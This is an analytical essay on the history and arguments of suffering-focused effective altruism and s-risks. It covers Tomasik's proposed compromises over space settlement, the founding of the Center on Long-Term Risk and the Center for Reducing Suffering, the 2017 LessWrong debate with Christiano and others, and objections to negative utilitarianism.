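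The same reasoning applies to space settlement, where the two sides are very unequal. Suppose settlement enthusiasts have a 90 per cent chance of winning and suffering reducers have 10 per cent. Instead of fighting, they could agree to settlement with safeguards, such as a ban on seeding planets with wildlife and limits on simulations of suffering minds. The enthusiasts would give up 5 per cent of what they want, and the safeguards would prevent 60 per cent of the suffering.

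| | Value to settlement enthusiasts | Value to suffering reducers |
|---|---|---|
| Struggle for control | 90 | 10 |
| Settlement with safeguards | 95 | 60 |

Both sides gain, and the weaker one gains much more. But if the enthusiasts were 98 per cent sure of winning, they would expect 98 points from a struggle and would turn down a deal worth 95. The reducers would then have to ask for safeguards that left the enthusiasts with more than 98 points. A weak group can therefore get only small concessions, so it has good reason to look for precautions that prevent a lot of suffering while taking very little from the other side.

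Tomasik accepted that such bargains reflect power, however unfair that seems. He also advised against settling too early, because the movement to help wild animals was small but might grow. He compared it to a start-up whose founders must decide whether to sell now or wait for a better price.

Tomasik also described agents who would refuse to compromise. Someone who believes that a brain's value rises with the square of its size would get only a quarter of the value from half the available matter, so they would prefer a 50 per cent chance of getting everything. He thought such agents were rare, and he worried more about enforcement, since a party in one galaxy can't easily check what another is doing millions of light years away. It would be easiest to agree before the first probes left, but for the agreement to last, the settlers' machines would have to keep their goals for billions of years,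 which he thought would be very hard.

In January 2014 Tomasik wrote a companion piece, *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*, about what to do when there is no formal deal. He argued that people should help groups with other values when doing so requires little sacrifice, and stop if those groups turn out to be uncooperative. He imagined two clubs at a fair promoting rival text editors, each convinced that the other's editor is harmful. Each club can help run the fair or work on its own booth. A club scores 10 points more by working on its booth, whatever the other does. But each club scores only 7.5 if both work on their booths, compared with 10 if both help run the fair. Since most groups meet again, and people remember who helped them, he expected cooperation to benefit groups in the long run.

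In the closing paragraph, Tomasik repeated his proposed deal over space settlement and advised people who favor settlement to focus more on making it humane than on making it likely.

Tomasik says the case for helping another group is stronger the more powerful that group is. This gives suffering reducers plenty of reason to help space enthusiasts, but gives the enthusiasts much less reason to help them in return, a weakness the essay doesn't address. He also argues that societies do better when everyone follows a norm of helping each other when it requires little sacrifice, and that people who are unsure of their own moral views have some reason to respect other people's. These arguments give the enthusiasts some reason to help, but a powerful group could accept both and still do very little.

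The argument changed Tomasik's own recommendations. He had stopped giving to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, around 2010 because he feared that preventing extinction might do net harm. By 2014 he was recommending donations to it again because he thought its research could benefit all value systems at once "through positive-sum compromise". He was still wary of other work to prevent extinction. He was ambivalent about Bostrom's institute because its work on dangers other than AI might make things worse by his standards, and promoting recovery from disasters seemed quite harmful to him.

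Researchers outside this circle later examined the same hope, that a minority motivated by the good could bargain its way to a very good future. In the abstract of *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse (2025), writing with William MacAskill, warns that threats and extortion could cancel or reverse the gains from bargaining. Suffering reducers are especially vulnerable to such threats because they would give up a lot to prevent suffering.

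### The article that introduced "s-risk"

A September 2016 article by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor brought the terms "suffering risk" and "s-risk" into use. The title of an earlier essay by Tomasik had referred to risks of astronomical future suffering, and Bostrom had written of a "hyper-existential catastrophe". The abbreviation "s-risk" had the advantage of resembling "x-risk", which people in AI safety already knew.

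Althaus and Gloor conceded to optimists that the future probably contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, perhaps much more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They presented s-risks as a plausible priority for many moral views, including those that treat suffering as one concern among several. Tomasik's forecast was gloomier, but their article starts with a claim that far more hopeful readers could accept.

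Althaus and Gloor's paper compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few are utopias by almost anyone's standards, many contain great happiness with some serious suffering, and some are terrible. Whether to buy depends on one's "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. At a rate of ten to one, reducing extinction risk is good only if the future's expected happiness is more than ten times its expected suffering. Some prominent effective altruists had told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. The two considered this ratio far too high, given how little anyone knows about the distant future.

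Althaus and Gloor's article argues that people who give extra weight to suffering should try to make the worst futures less likely. In their view, creating vast happiness without vast suffering takes great control over the future, whereas avoiding the worst outcomes might be easier. Few people were working on this, so they expected some easy gains. That neglect is a reason to look for interventions, but it doesn't show that any exist, and the article suggests only a broad category, AI safety work that focuses on the worst failures.

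In the article's main text, the Center on Long-Term Risk tells s-risk reducers to compromise with those who want a cosmic future for humanity and to "complement these efforts by taking care of the things that could go wrong". It avoids asking anyone to oppose work against extinction. The more divisive possibilities are in the footnotes, including one that disaster shelters could lead to worse futures if the survivors rebuilt with worse values and fiercer arms races. Editors revised the article in 2019 and later, so some of the phrasing may be newer than 2016, but the call for cooperation matches what Tomasik had been writing since 2013.

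The article got a weak reception when someone shared it on LessWrong that October. The following month, the user ignoranceprior created a short wiki page about FRI, according to the edit history on the Alignment Forum. Althaus and Gloor argued that people neglect s-risks because they flinch from horrific possibilities, whereas preventing extinction also appeals to their wish to save themselves and their families. Their explanation can't fully account for the weak reception in October, because LessWrong users discussed s-risks at length the following year, after Max Daniel's talk.

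Johnson (2017), in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, objected to FRI's views on consciousness but wrote that if people were coming round to s-risks, "much of the credit goes to FRI". This is one observer's opinion, though Johnson had no obvious reason to flatter the institute.

### A new name, independence and new leaders

EAF handed its work for the German-speaking effective altruism community to other groups in 2018. It moved to London in late 2019 to attract and keep staff and to work with researchers there and in Oxford. It hired Jesse Clifton as research director and published an agenda on conflict and cooperation involving AI. In March 2020 it renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and kept the EAF name only for the legal entity.

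The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) said its old name sounded "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group. "Institute" is also a protected term in Britain. Staff and friends had come up with more than 600 possible names. The group left "suffering" out of the new name and put it in the tagline, because academics and others outside effective altruism tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. Tomasik had made the opposite choice when he renamed his website, but he was writing for the general public, while CLR wanted to work with academics.

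The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported having about ten full-time equivalents by late 2020. At the end of 2021 it moved its operations to an independent British charity, whose stated purposes are to advance education about emerging technologies and to pursue other charitable aims, chiefly grantmaking. These purposes do not mention suffering, probably more because of charity law than a change of mission, since CLR still describes its goal as reducing s-risks. The Effective Altruism Foundation kept collecting donations for CLR and supporting it in other ways. The foundation entered formal liquidation on 16 December 2024 and ceased operations in 2025.

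The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lost two leaders in 2025. Clifton, by then executive director, stepped down in January. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director. Taylor left in August, and Niels Warncke took over leadership of experimental research. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says that departures in 2024 and 2025 forced the organization to cut back on community building. Clifton and Taylor remain involved as members of the board of trustees.

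All three successors first came to CLR as summer research fellows, Cook in 2021, Taylor in 2022 and Warncke in 2024. Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads the conceptual research, also started as a summer fellow. The first generation had met through forums and local groups, but by 2025 CLR was drawing leaders from its own fellowship program.

### The Center for Reducing Suffering

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded a second organization, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), in 2020. Baumann had published research with FRI and is now a CLR trustee, so the two organizations are unlikely to be strong rivals. Tomasik advises both.

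The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) covers a wider range of subjects than CLR, which concentrates on advanced AI and especially on how to prevent conflict between powerful systems. CRS recommends three broad approaches, only one of which is shaping new technologies. It also researches suffering-focused ethics and introduces newcomers to the field. Its plans for 2026 included a fellowship for beginners, in-person meetings and a book by Vinding. It publishes weekly posts, while CLR keeps much of its strategic research private. CRS also continues to argue for compromise. *Why altruists should be cooperative*, an essay on its site, cites both of Tomasik's essays.

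The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) gets all its money from individual donors, whereas the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also has institutional funders. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a goal of 200,000 dollars, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff. Half that would have let CRS keep its key people. CLR was asking for 400,000 dollars at about the same time, on top of its other funding. Relying only on individual donors means CRS doesn't depend on any one foundation's priorities, but it leaves little room for growth, and CRS wrote in the fundraiser that it was looking into outside funding.

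In a June 2022 note, reposted in *Brian Tomasik on charity* (Grilo, 2024), Tomasik ranked CRS slightly ahead of CLR because CRS needed the money more. He planned to give his own wealth to animal welfare charities. He wrote that research on the far future could feel very abstract and that it was hard to know whether such research did any good on balance, so he also wanted to reduce suffering in the short run.

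## How did LessWrong weigh suffering risks against extinction in 2017?

The article that introduced the term "s-risk" got little attention on LessWrong in October 2016. In 2017 Kaj Sotala posted a link there to a conference talk with much the same content, and the post drew 106 comments. The participants included Wei Dai, Carl Shulman, several people from FRI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who did not share FRI's focus on suffering. They argued at length about points that had received only a few sentences in 2012.

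### The talk in Boston

Max Daniel of FRI gave the talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* at EA Global Boston, a conference for effective altruists. He began with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta is an upload, a human mind running on a small computer, and she refuses to work as a virtual assistant. Matt, whose job is to make uploads comply, speeds up her time so that she spends months in solitary confinement while a few seconds pass for him. He wants her to obey and has no wish to hurt her for its own sake.

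The title of Daniel's talk is true by definition. Bostrom had sorted risks by scope, meaning how many individuals they affect, and severity, meaning how bad the outcome is for each one. A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Daniel defined s-risks as the risks at the far end of both scales, but he warned his audience not to conclude that preventing them must be the best thing to do. It wouldn't matter how bad s-risks were if they had no chance of happening or nobody could do anything about them.

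Daniel said that cosmic-scale suffering could sound absurd without being improbable, because people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an example of something that has never happened. He added that the AI many in his audience already feared could also settle space and run huge numbers of minds, and that few philosophers of mind rule out suffering in machines. He concluded that s-risks were "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, and that anyone who worried only about extinction had the burden of proof.

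This is the weakest step in the talk, because two outcomes can depend on the same technology and still have very different probabilities. Suppose an AI disaster becomes an s-risk only if machines can suffer, the AI has a use for vast numbers of minds, and those minds are mostly miserable. If each condition has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, only one disaster in eight is an s-risk. Some s-risks don't begin with such a disaster, which brings the two probabilities closer, but Daniel gave no estimate.

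A LessWrong user called tristanm also thought Daniel had not argued the claim well. He considered conflict the most plausible cause of s-risks, but expected a single superintelligence to take control before rival ones could fight for long. Sotala replied that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and still have many competing powers. Tristanm also doubted that artificial agents would need pain, since they could calculate directly what served their goals. Daniel had answered a similar question in Boston by saying that AI systems of the time often learned from reward signals, and that sentient systems might learn the same way.

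Daniel admitted that nobody understood very well how to reduce s-risks. To show how such work could differ from preventing extinction, Daniel imagined a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. This would hardly help against extinction, since the AI could kill everyone in its first year, but it would prevent suffering that lasted more than 1,000 years. Disaster shelters, by contrast, make people more likely to survive but do little to change what kind of future the survivors create. Daniel therefore thought that people who took s-risks seriously should care more about AI relative to dangers such as pandemics and asteroids.

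### The plain, the peak and the pit

The most enthusiastic reader, a user called cousin_it, called the talk "the most important thing I've read on LW in a long time". He reasoned that an s-risk outcome could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, which would make it right to focus on s-risks. He asked whether anyone had good counterarguments.

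Daniel had avoided this reasoning, saying that concern about s-risks was not Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so bad that even a tiny chance of it should decide how a person lives. Cousin_it's argument can work with quite small probabilities, and another user said it sounded like a recipe for Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone's money by making an absurdly large threat or promise. Cousin_it replied that this was true only for someone who thought one-in-a-million events were as rare as meeting God in person.

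Cousin_it compared the superintelligences that humans might build to a landscape in which height stands for how good the outcome is. Most of it is a flat plain of paperclip maximizers and similar systems that kill everyone. A friendly AI is a tall, sharp peak, surrounded by an astronomically deep pit of AIs that are almost friendly or that have designs people would find natural. He had not worried about s-risks because he had always known they were less likely than extinction. He now thought he should have compared the likelihood of the pit with that of the peak, and wrote, "If the pit is more likely, I'd rather have the plain."

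Suppose extinction has a value of zero. An attempt to build a friendly AI has probability p of succeeding, an outcome with value V, and probability q of producing a hellscape, an outcome with value −D. The attempt is better than extinction only if pV is greater than qD. Cousin_it suggested that one hellscape might balance out a hundred universes in which friendly AI wins. D would then be 100 times V, and the attempt would do more harm than good if a hellscape were more than one-hundredth as likely as success.

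Wei Dai asked whether cousin_it hadn't already realized in 2012 that the worst AIs are close to friendly ones, an idea LessWrong users discussed that year. Cousin_it replied that he hadn't realized then how bad the outcome could be. He now thought that an AI could do far more harm than a friendly AI could do good, because pain is easier to produce than the things people value.

A user called Lumifer disputed the idea that terrible outcomes lie close to good ones. He said that the neighbour of chocolate ice cream is strawberry ice cream, and that having ghost pepper extract poured into your mouth is the opposite of what you wanted. Someone replied that in a computer program, the instructions to return a value and to return its negative differ by one character. Another user compared driving to a shop with driving into its wall. These replies show that a small mistake can have terrible results,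 but not that most small mistakes do. Cousin_it conceded that not every error would lead to a hellscape, but argued that even a 1 per cent chance might be enough.

Another commenter thought extinction far more plausible, because an s-risk seemed to require getting about 90 per cent of the way to a safe AI and then turning sharply away from it. The user Viliam answered that this confused maximizing human suffering with producing an astronomical amount of it. An AI would need a good model of human values to make people suffer as much as possible, he argued, but a ruler such as an "immortal Pol Pot with space travel" could cause suffering on an enormous scale just by filling space with people living in bad conditions and stopping them from leaving.

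One limit of the landscape as a guide to action is that safety researchers can't choose the plain, because other people will keep trying to build useful AI regardless. Safety work might turn a system that would simply have killed everyone into a near miss, or a near miss into a success. Whether it helps by cousin_it's standards depends on which happens more often, and nobody in the thread tried to estimate that.

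### Christiano's reply

Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than the outcomes cousin_it was comparing them with, and that the available ways to reduce them were perhaps 10 times less effective. Together, these guesses imply that work on s-risks is more valuable than preventing extinction only if an s-risk outcome is over 1,000 times worse than extinction. Christiano agreed that someone who really believed it was a million times worse should be concerned mainly with s-risks. By his figures, work on s-risks would then be 1,000 times more valuable than preventing extinction.

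Christiano's factor of 100 differs greatly from Daniel's "not much more unlikely", partly because they were counting different things. Christiano thought that even a negative utilitarian should care only about optimized suffering, which results when a powerful agent tries to create as much suffering as possible. He thought suffering that occurs as a by-product would be tiny in comparison. Most of Daniel's examples were by-products. Of the routes in Daniel's talk, only conflict and a category labelled "???" made sense to Christiano as causes of optimized suffering.

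He also rejected the figure of a million. A person might arrive at it by giving equal credence to two theories. Theory A values a good future at 1 and a bad one at -2,000,000, while theory B values them at 2,000,000 and -2,000,000. Since extinction means losing the good future, the bad future is 2,000,000 times as bad as extinction on theory A and equally bad on theory B, and the average of those two ratios is about a million.

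| | Value of a good future | Cost of a bad future | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 1 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Theory B | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| Average of the column | 1,000,000.5 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000.5 |

The average of the ratios is about a million. But someone choosing what to work on wants to know how much is at stake on each side, so they should average the values and costs before taking the ratio. The average cost is 2,000,000 and the average value is 1,000,000.5, so the ratio of the averages is about 2. With Christiano's discount of 1,000, preventing extinction is then about 500 times more valuable than work on s-risks. Averaging the ratios is wrong because it reduces theory B to a minor correction, even though a good future is worth two million times as much on theory B as on theory A.

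This depends on measuring both theories in the same unit. If theory B had instead put the good future's value and the bad future's badness at 1 each, it would still lead to the same choices, because dividing all of a theory's values by the same positive number doesn't change how it ranks the options. But the average value of a good future would then be 1, the average badness of a bad one would be 1,000,000.5, and the ratio of the averages would again be about a million. The table's two theories, which now match on the bad future and differ on the good one, would then match on the good future and differ on the bad one.

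If the theories are about facts, there can be a right answer. Someone who knows how much pleasure and pain matter, and how much pain a given amount of energy can produce, but not how much pleasure it can produce, can use a single scale throughout. Christiano thought there was more than a 25 per cent chance that good experiences could be produced as efficiently as bad ones. If the disvalue of the bad future is fixed at 2,000,000, the average value of a good future is at least 500,000, so the ratio of bad to good is at most about 4.

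Moral theories don't come with a shared scale for comparing their values. Christiano cited a post by Tomasik, evidently Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, which gives the example of Jim, who is happy until he develops cancer at 23 and dies after several months of pain. A traditional utilitarian scores his happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1, for a total of +9. A negative-leaning utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighed the happiness by ten to one. If this is scored as +10 and −100, the total is −90, and someone who gives each view equal credence gets an average of −40.5. If it is scored as +0.1 and −1, the total is −0.9, and the average is +4.05. Whether Jim's life is good or bad on average therefore depends on the scale chosen for the negative-leaning view, even though both utilitarians' views stay the same.

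Tomasik concluded that people should avoid taking such averages across moral views. He preferred to imagine a parliament in which each view has a faction, and the factions bargain and divide the resources. His post therefore supports only part of Christiano's position. It undermines the claim that an even chance of a ratio of two million amounts to a ratio of a million, but where the uncertainty is moral, it doesn't support a ratio of 2 either. Christiano thought that responsible use of moral uncertainty would tend to push people away from cousin_it's "fanatical view". Tomasik's parliament would do this, because a suffering-focused faction with half the seats could not spend all the resources.

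Cousin_it replied that Tomasik's post was more about insects and quarks, and that he felt less uncertain about large amounts of human suffering. But the same arithmetic applies to humans, as the case of Jim illustrates.

People who compare the welfare of different animals have continued to argue about this. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* also observes that the results can differ radically depending on the unit, and concludes that anyone who compares values across theories should state the common measure and, if possible, justify it. Its author was sceptical of all such comparisons until about December 2023, partly because of Tomasik's argument. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* accepts that Tomasik was right about some ways of combining estimates but denies that the objection applies to the project's method. Nobody in the 2017 thread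 proposed a common measure for suffering-focused and traditional views.

### Is pain cheaper than pleasure?

Cousin_it's ratio depended on pain taking far fewer resources to produce than anything people value. Shulman's 2012 essay had argued that the best possible hardware could produce pleasure as efficiently as pain. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, that essay introduced the word "hedonium" for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and it used "dolorium" for resources arranged to produce as much pain as possible.

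Cousin_it said that a universe full of pleasure and another full of pain, taken together, feel strongly negative. He would refuse to create a box of pleasure and a box of pain, even if both took the same resources. Shulman suspected that people making this comparison imagine a much stronger pain than pleasure. He agreed that, with present technology, causing intense pain takes fewer resources than causing intense pleasure, and he attributed this to evolution. Because animals look for easy ways to get pleasure, they evolved limits on it, such as enjoying food less when full and getting bored with repeated play. They don't look for easy ways to hurt themselves, so there was less need for safeguards against misuse of the pain system. He thought that engineers with fine control over a nervous system or a digital mind could create pleasures for which people would accept an equal duration of the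 worst pains.

Tomasik accepts part of this picture. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, on the Reducing Suffering site, he cites Shulman's explanation for why the worst moments of a life are usually more intense than the best. He adds that, for most of us, no emotional event would be worth enduring torture for the same number of minutes. These points describe existing animals, whereas Shulman was talking about minds not yet built.

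Cousin_it granted that engineers could build agents whose pleasure and pain take equal resources to produce. He doubted that humans, even after long reflection, would care enough about such strange minds to give them the universe. Shulman replied that a person deaf from birth can still have reason to value hearing music after an operation, and that people fear tortures they have never experienced. He argued that if unfamiliar pains count, unfamiliar pleasures should too. In his last answer, Cousin_it said that music is known to be mostly safe, but a series of changes to what he enjoyed might turn him into something like a paperclip maximizer, so as a precaution he discounted such minds for the time being.

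Wei Dai noticed that "easier" had two meanings in the discussion. Satisfying human values might be complicated and take a long time to get right, but not use much more matter or energy once someone knew how. Knutsson makes the converse point that even if the finished hardware were equally efficient, machines for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to design. He also doubts that the claim of equal efficiency means anything definite. He suggests that asking whether a joule produces more pleasure or more pain is a bit like asking whether it produces more fear or more pride, since nobody has said what one unit of either would be.

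The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises a more basic objection. If people mainly seek relief from needs and desires, perfect contentment may be the best possible state, with nothing better to match the worst suffering. Shulman's position assumes that a state better than contentment is possible, and engineering alone can't settle whether it is.

### Many roads to bad futures

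David Althaus gave a different reason to expect more bad futures than good ones. He wrote that for most people a good future is conjunctive, meaning that it requires many things together, such as eliminating or greatly reducing pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness, some forms of inequality, and death. Bad futures are disjunctive, because any one of several causes is enough, including sadistic programmers, a totalitarian regime, or an AI that goes wrong while learning human values or modifying itself. He added that even an untalented writer can invent a convincing dystopia, while hardly anyone can describe a utopia in concrete detail.

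If each of the six conditions on Althaus's list independently had a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all six would be 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. Nearly half of these futures would therefore fail at least one condition. But a future that failed only on loneliness or inequality would be flawed without being an s-risk. The argument shows that an excellent future is hard to reach, but not how many of the failures would involve astronomical suffering. Many of the paths Althaus listed could also lead to extinction.

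The six conditions are not independent either. Althaus acknowledged that a friendly AI that did what humanity would want on reflection could meet them all at once, though he thought many things had to go right to build one. Cousin_it wondered whether a similar shortcut could rule out the worst futures. If researchers could work out what consciousness is and tell an AI what counts as suffering, they might not have to specify the rest of human values. Lukas Gloor thought some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might already be working on a related idea, a test that would tell an AI which programs are certainly not persons. He warned against an absolute ban on programs that suffer, in case it ruled out designs that were safer in other ways.

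Gloor also explained that the number of ways the future could go wrong may matter less than it seems, because people will try to create good futures, while most of the suffering in bad ones would be accidental. Suppose accidental bad futures are ten times as likely as deliberately good ones, but turn only a thousandth as much of their resources into suffering as the good ones turn into happiness. Expected happiness would still be 100 times expected suffering. Althaus's argument is about how often things go wrong, so answering this objection would also require an estimate of how bad accidental futures would be.

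### Waiting for better answers

Wei Dai thought it was too early to decide whether humanity's survival was good or bad for reducing suffering. The answer would depend on unsolved problems in ethics and in decision theory, the study of rational choice, and he expected people who tried to answer now to get it wrong. He wanted to keep civilization going until it understood these problems better. He argued that if people today can work out that preventing extinction is a mistake, a well-designed AI in charge of civilization could also work it out and act on it. He also asked why, if it would be too late to change course by then, it wasn't too late already.

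Tomasik had rejected a similar argument for waiting because he didn't trust later generations to do the right thing. Gloor had a narrower version of this worry, that an AI might start with slightly wrong assumptions about probability or decision theory and never correct them, although he thought a flawed design could also plausibly repair itself. Waiting has considerable value if whoever is in charge later is careful and open to argument, but the futures that worry FRI most are largely ones in which nobody like that has control.

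Christiano said that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but that the argument failed for anyone committed to a suffering-focused view, who would prefer that the average civilization not exist. He thought people's strong hatred of suffering, which might seem to make humanity an exception, could make things worse by inviting threats to create suffering. He wrote that "almost all s-risks occur precisely because of civilizations that hate suffering". If that were right, suffering reducers who gained power and resources might only become better targets.

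Christiano did not think the matter was settled. Earlier in the thread he had guessed that mature civilizations of this kind reduce s-risks on the whole, because they have the influence to prevent suffering and would be sensible about threats. He thought immature ones probably create much of the incentive for threats but have almost no influence. Wei Dai found it just as plausible that civilizations that hate suffering reduce total suffering, and saw this as one more reason to wait.

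The best direct way Christiano could think of to reduce s-risks was to make civilization less vulnerable to extortion, an aim that surrogate goals (decoys for threats) would later serve. He still ranked this well below work on making AI do what its developers intend. He thought most work on extortion could wait until that problem was solved, unless people failed to solve it and committed themselves to a mistaken theory of how to respond to threats.

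### Agreement on a division of labour

The two sides agreed most about what to do next. Christiano thought that studying s-risks and looking for new ways to reduce them was much more attractive than any known intervention, and probably worth some resources even for people who weigh happiness and suffering in the usual way. He also argued that if only people with suffering-focused views did this work, they would have a strong incentive to win converts, which he thought would be relatively bad for everyone else. If other effective altruists did some of it, that incentive would shrink, and suffering reducers could in return do less that tended "to lead to the destruction of the world". Sotala agreed not to destroy the world and said he supported the compromise.

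This was close to the bargain Tomasik had been proposing since 2013, but Christiano belonged to the more powerful side. Tomasik's essays had given that side little reason to make concessions to a small group. Christiano offered a self-interested reason, that his side would lose less by doing a little research on s-risks than by fighting over values.

Gloor also thought that people who lean toward suffering-focused views gain if others take a position on s-risks soon, while those who expect the upside of good futures to be at least as large gain by telling everyone to keep reflecting. He saw some advantage in continued reflection, because everyone could then work toward the same goal, a safe AI that helps people think through their values.

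Gloor also made the clearest concession in the thread. He was confident that s-risks should come first only for people who think reducing suffering matters a great deal more than promoting happiness. He didn't find Shulman's efficiency argument at all convincing, but he accepted that extinction was probably still the more important problem for people who did. He wrote that the choice depends on how suffering-focused someone's values are. Daniel's talk had mostly left this contested moral question in the background. Gloor's claim was much weaker than cousin_it's, although he was one of the two people who had introduced the term.

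EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), held on 17–23 March, put a broader version of the question to the forum's users, asking whether it was better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. In the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week*, one user classed nearly all existential risk from AI as a threat to the value of those futures, even if every human died, because some successor from Earth would live on. By that definition, cousin_it's plain is a kind of survival, and work on AI no longer counts mainly as preventing extinction.

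### What changed readers' minds

Cousin_it said he had seen similar articles before, but "somehow this was the first one that shook me". He said the talk had corrected his mistake of thinking he didn't need to worry about s-risks because they were less likely than extinction. But the argument he found strongest, that pain is much easier to create than human value, did not come from the talk. When Wei Dai couldn't find it there and asked for the source, Cousin_it said he had thought of it the day before and wasn't sure it was true.

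Althaus asked why the 2016 article hadn't had the same effect, and whether it had "catastrophically" failed to explain the idea. A user called casebash thought many readers, himself included, hadn't known about s-risks or how bad they could be. He gave much of the credit to the catchy name and to having it in the title. The term had appeared in the earlier article but not in its title. Casebash added that someone could read that article's summary, introduction and conclusion without learning that s-risks might be far worse than other risks. Gloor answered that he and Althaus had balanced the article on purpose, but he was concerned that the point had not come across. The title that got people's attention made a claim that was true by Daniel's definition, but he had told his audience not to rely on that claim.

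People reported changing their beliefs and paying attention to something they had ignored, but nobody announced a new job or a donation. Cousin_it called the experience "quite a shock" and said he needed time to think about what could be done.

Other readers disliked the presentation. One had to scroll so far to find out what an s-risk was that he had lost interest by then, mainly because he thought it useless to generalize from fiction. Daniel responded by adding a definition at the top of the page. Lumifer objected to Daniel's comparison of s-risks with factory farming, which Lumifer considered an efficient way to produce a lot of food at a reasonable cost. Tomasik explained that Daniel meant how bad things were for each individual, regardless of how many there were, but Lumifer thought anyone who wrote such a sentence was out of touch with ordinary people.

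## Does the priority depend on a contested ethical view?

In the 2017 LessWrong discussion, Lukas Gloor conceded that s-risks should come first only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness. In a 2013 exchange on the same site, a user pointed out that even Tomasik expected future happiness to exceed future suffering by a factor of 2 to 50, if people traded pain against pleasure at ordinary rates. Tomasik agreed that the range seemed reasonable but called the ordinary rates "insane". As he understood them, they meant accepting a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. At his own rate, he thought expected future suffering would almost certainly outweigh expected happiness.

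Someone replied that Tomasik used "insane" just to mean very different from the rate he happened to endorse. Another user suspected that people come closer to Tomasik's rate when they think about helping others rather than themselves. The reply to this listed counterexamples: people don't generally put down a pet that has a painful but treatable injury, campaign to end the pain of childbirth by reducing births, or consider one instance of torture worse than many deaths. The argument was almost entirely about values, and no one challenged Tomasik's forecast.

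### A test with two ratios

Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, separated the moral judgement from the forecast. His N-ratio, the exchange rate from his 2016 article with Gloor, is the number of units of good needed to outweigh one unit of bad. His E-ratio is the number of units of good that someone expects the future to contain for each unit of bad. By that person's estimates, the future is net negative if their N-ratio is greater than their E-ratio.

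Tomasik's range of 2 to 50 implies between 0.5 and 0.02 units of suffering per unit of happiness. He measured at ordinary rates, so a person who accepts those rates has an N-ratio of 1. The table gives the product of the N-ratio and the suffering per unit of happiness for that person and for two people who give suffering more weight.

| Weight on suffering (ordinary = 1) | Optimistic forecast (0.02) | Pessimistic forecast (0.5) |
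|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 50 |

Someone with ordinary values would judge the future good under both forecasts, and someone who gives suffering 100 times the ordinary weight would judge it bad under both. The judgment depends on the forecast only for people who give suffering between 2 and 50 times the ordinary weight.

Tomasik was far outside that band. He had written on Felicifia that he would want thousands of years of happy life in exchange for one minute of burning at the stake. A thousand years is about 26,000 times as long as two weeks, so he gave the worst suffering at least 26,000 times its ordinary weight. He presumably gave milder suffering less weight. But even on the optimistic forecast, the total would be negative if torture made up as little as about 0.2 per cent of future suffering, measured at ordinary rates.

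A single N-ratio may be too simple. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for an hour of such a life. He also doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units, so a ratio of 100 to 1 means little until someone specifies which goods and bads they are comparing. And the test only shows whether a future is worth having. To decide what to work on, people also need to know what they can change and what others are already doing.

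### Ord's objections

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord (2013) tried to talk friends in effective altruism out of giving suffering this kind of priority. He distinguished four versions of negative utilitarianism and gave a separate objection to each.

| Version | Role of happiness | Ord's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | None | It doesn't matter if a joyful utopia declines until its only pleasures are muzak and potatoes |
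| Lexical | Breaks ties | It would be right to ruin the utopia to spare one person a prick from a rose thorn |
| Lexical threshold | Can outweigh mild suffering, but never the worst | At some point, slightly more suffering must be infinitely worse |
| Weak | Counts for less than suffering | There is no common unit in which suffering could count for more |

The argument against the threshold version starts with a series of levels of suffering, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each level is only finitely many times as bad as the one below, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. If there are 1,000 steps up from the pinprick and each doubles the badness, the factor is 2^1000, a finite number with 302 digits. If a happy year can outweigh a pinprick, then enough happiness can outweigh the agony. A defender of the threshold has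 to accept a sudden jump in badness between two neighboring levels, or say that beyond some point extra happiness can no longer add even a tiny amount of value.

Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, accepts the jump and places the threshold at the point where the person suffering judges that nothing could ever outweigh it. He cites Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in 1973 and begged to die during ten months of forced treatment. Cowart later earned a law degree, married and considered his life happy, but still held that no happiness could make up for what he had gone through. Vinding grants that someone in extreme bliss might judge that it outweighs even the worst suffering, but he sides with the sufferer because he thinks we should sympathize with whoever is worst off. His account makes the threshold less arbitrary, but it assumes the priority that Ord disputes.

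In a short video, Benthamite proposes a common unit for the weak version. The happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles has one unit of happiness, and the most miserable brain that could be built from the same particles has one unit of suffering. With these units, it makes sense to say that suffering counts twice as much as happiness. But the extra weight might only reflect that the worst possible brain is further from neutral than the best one, which a classical utilitarian could accept.

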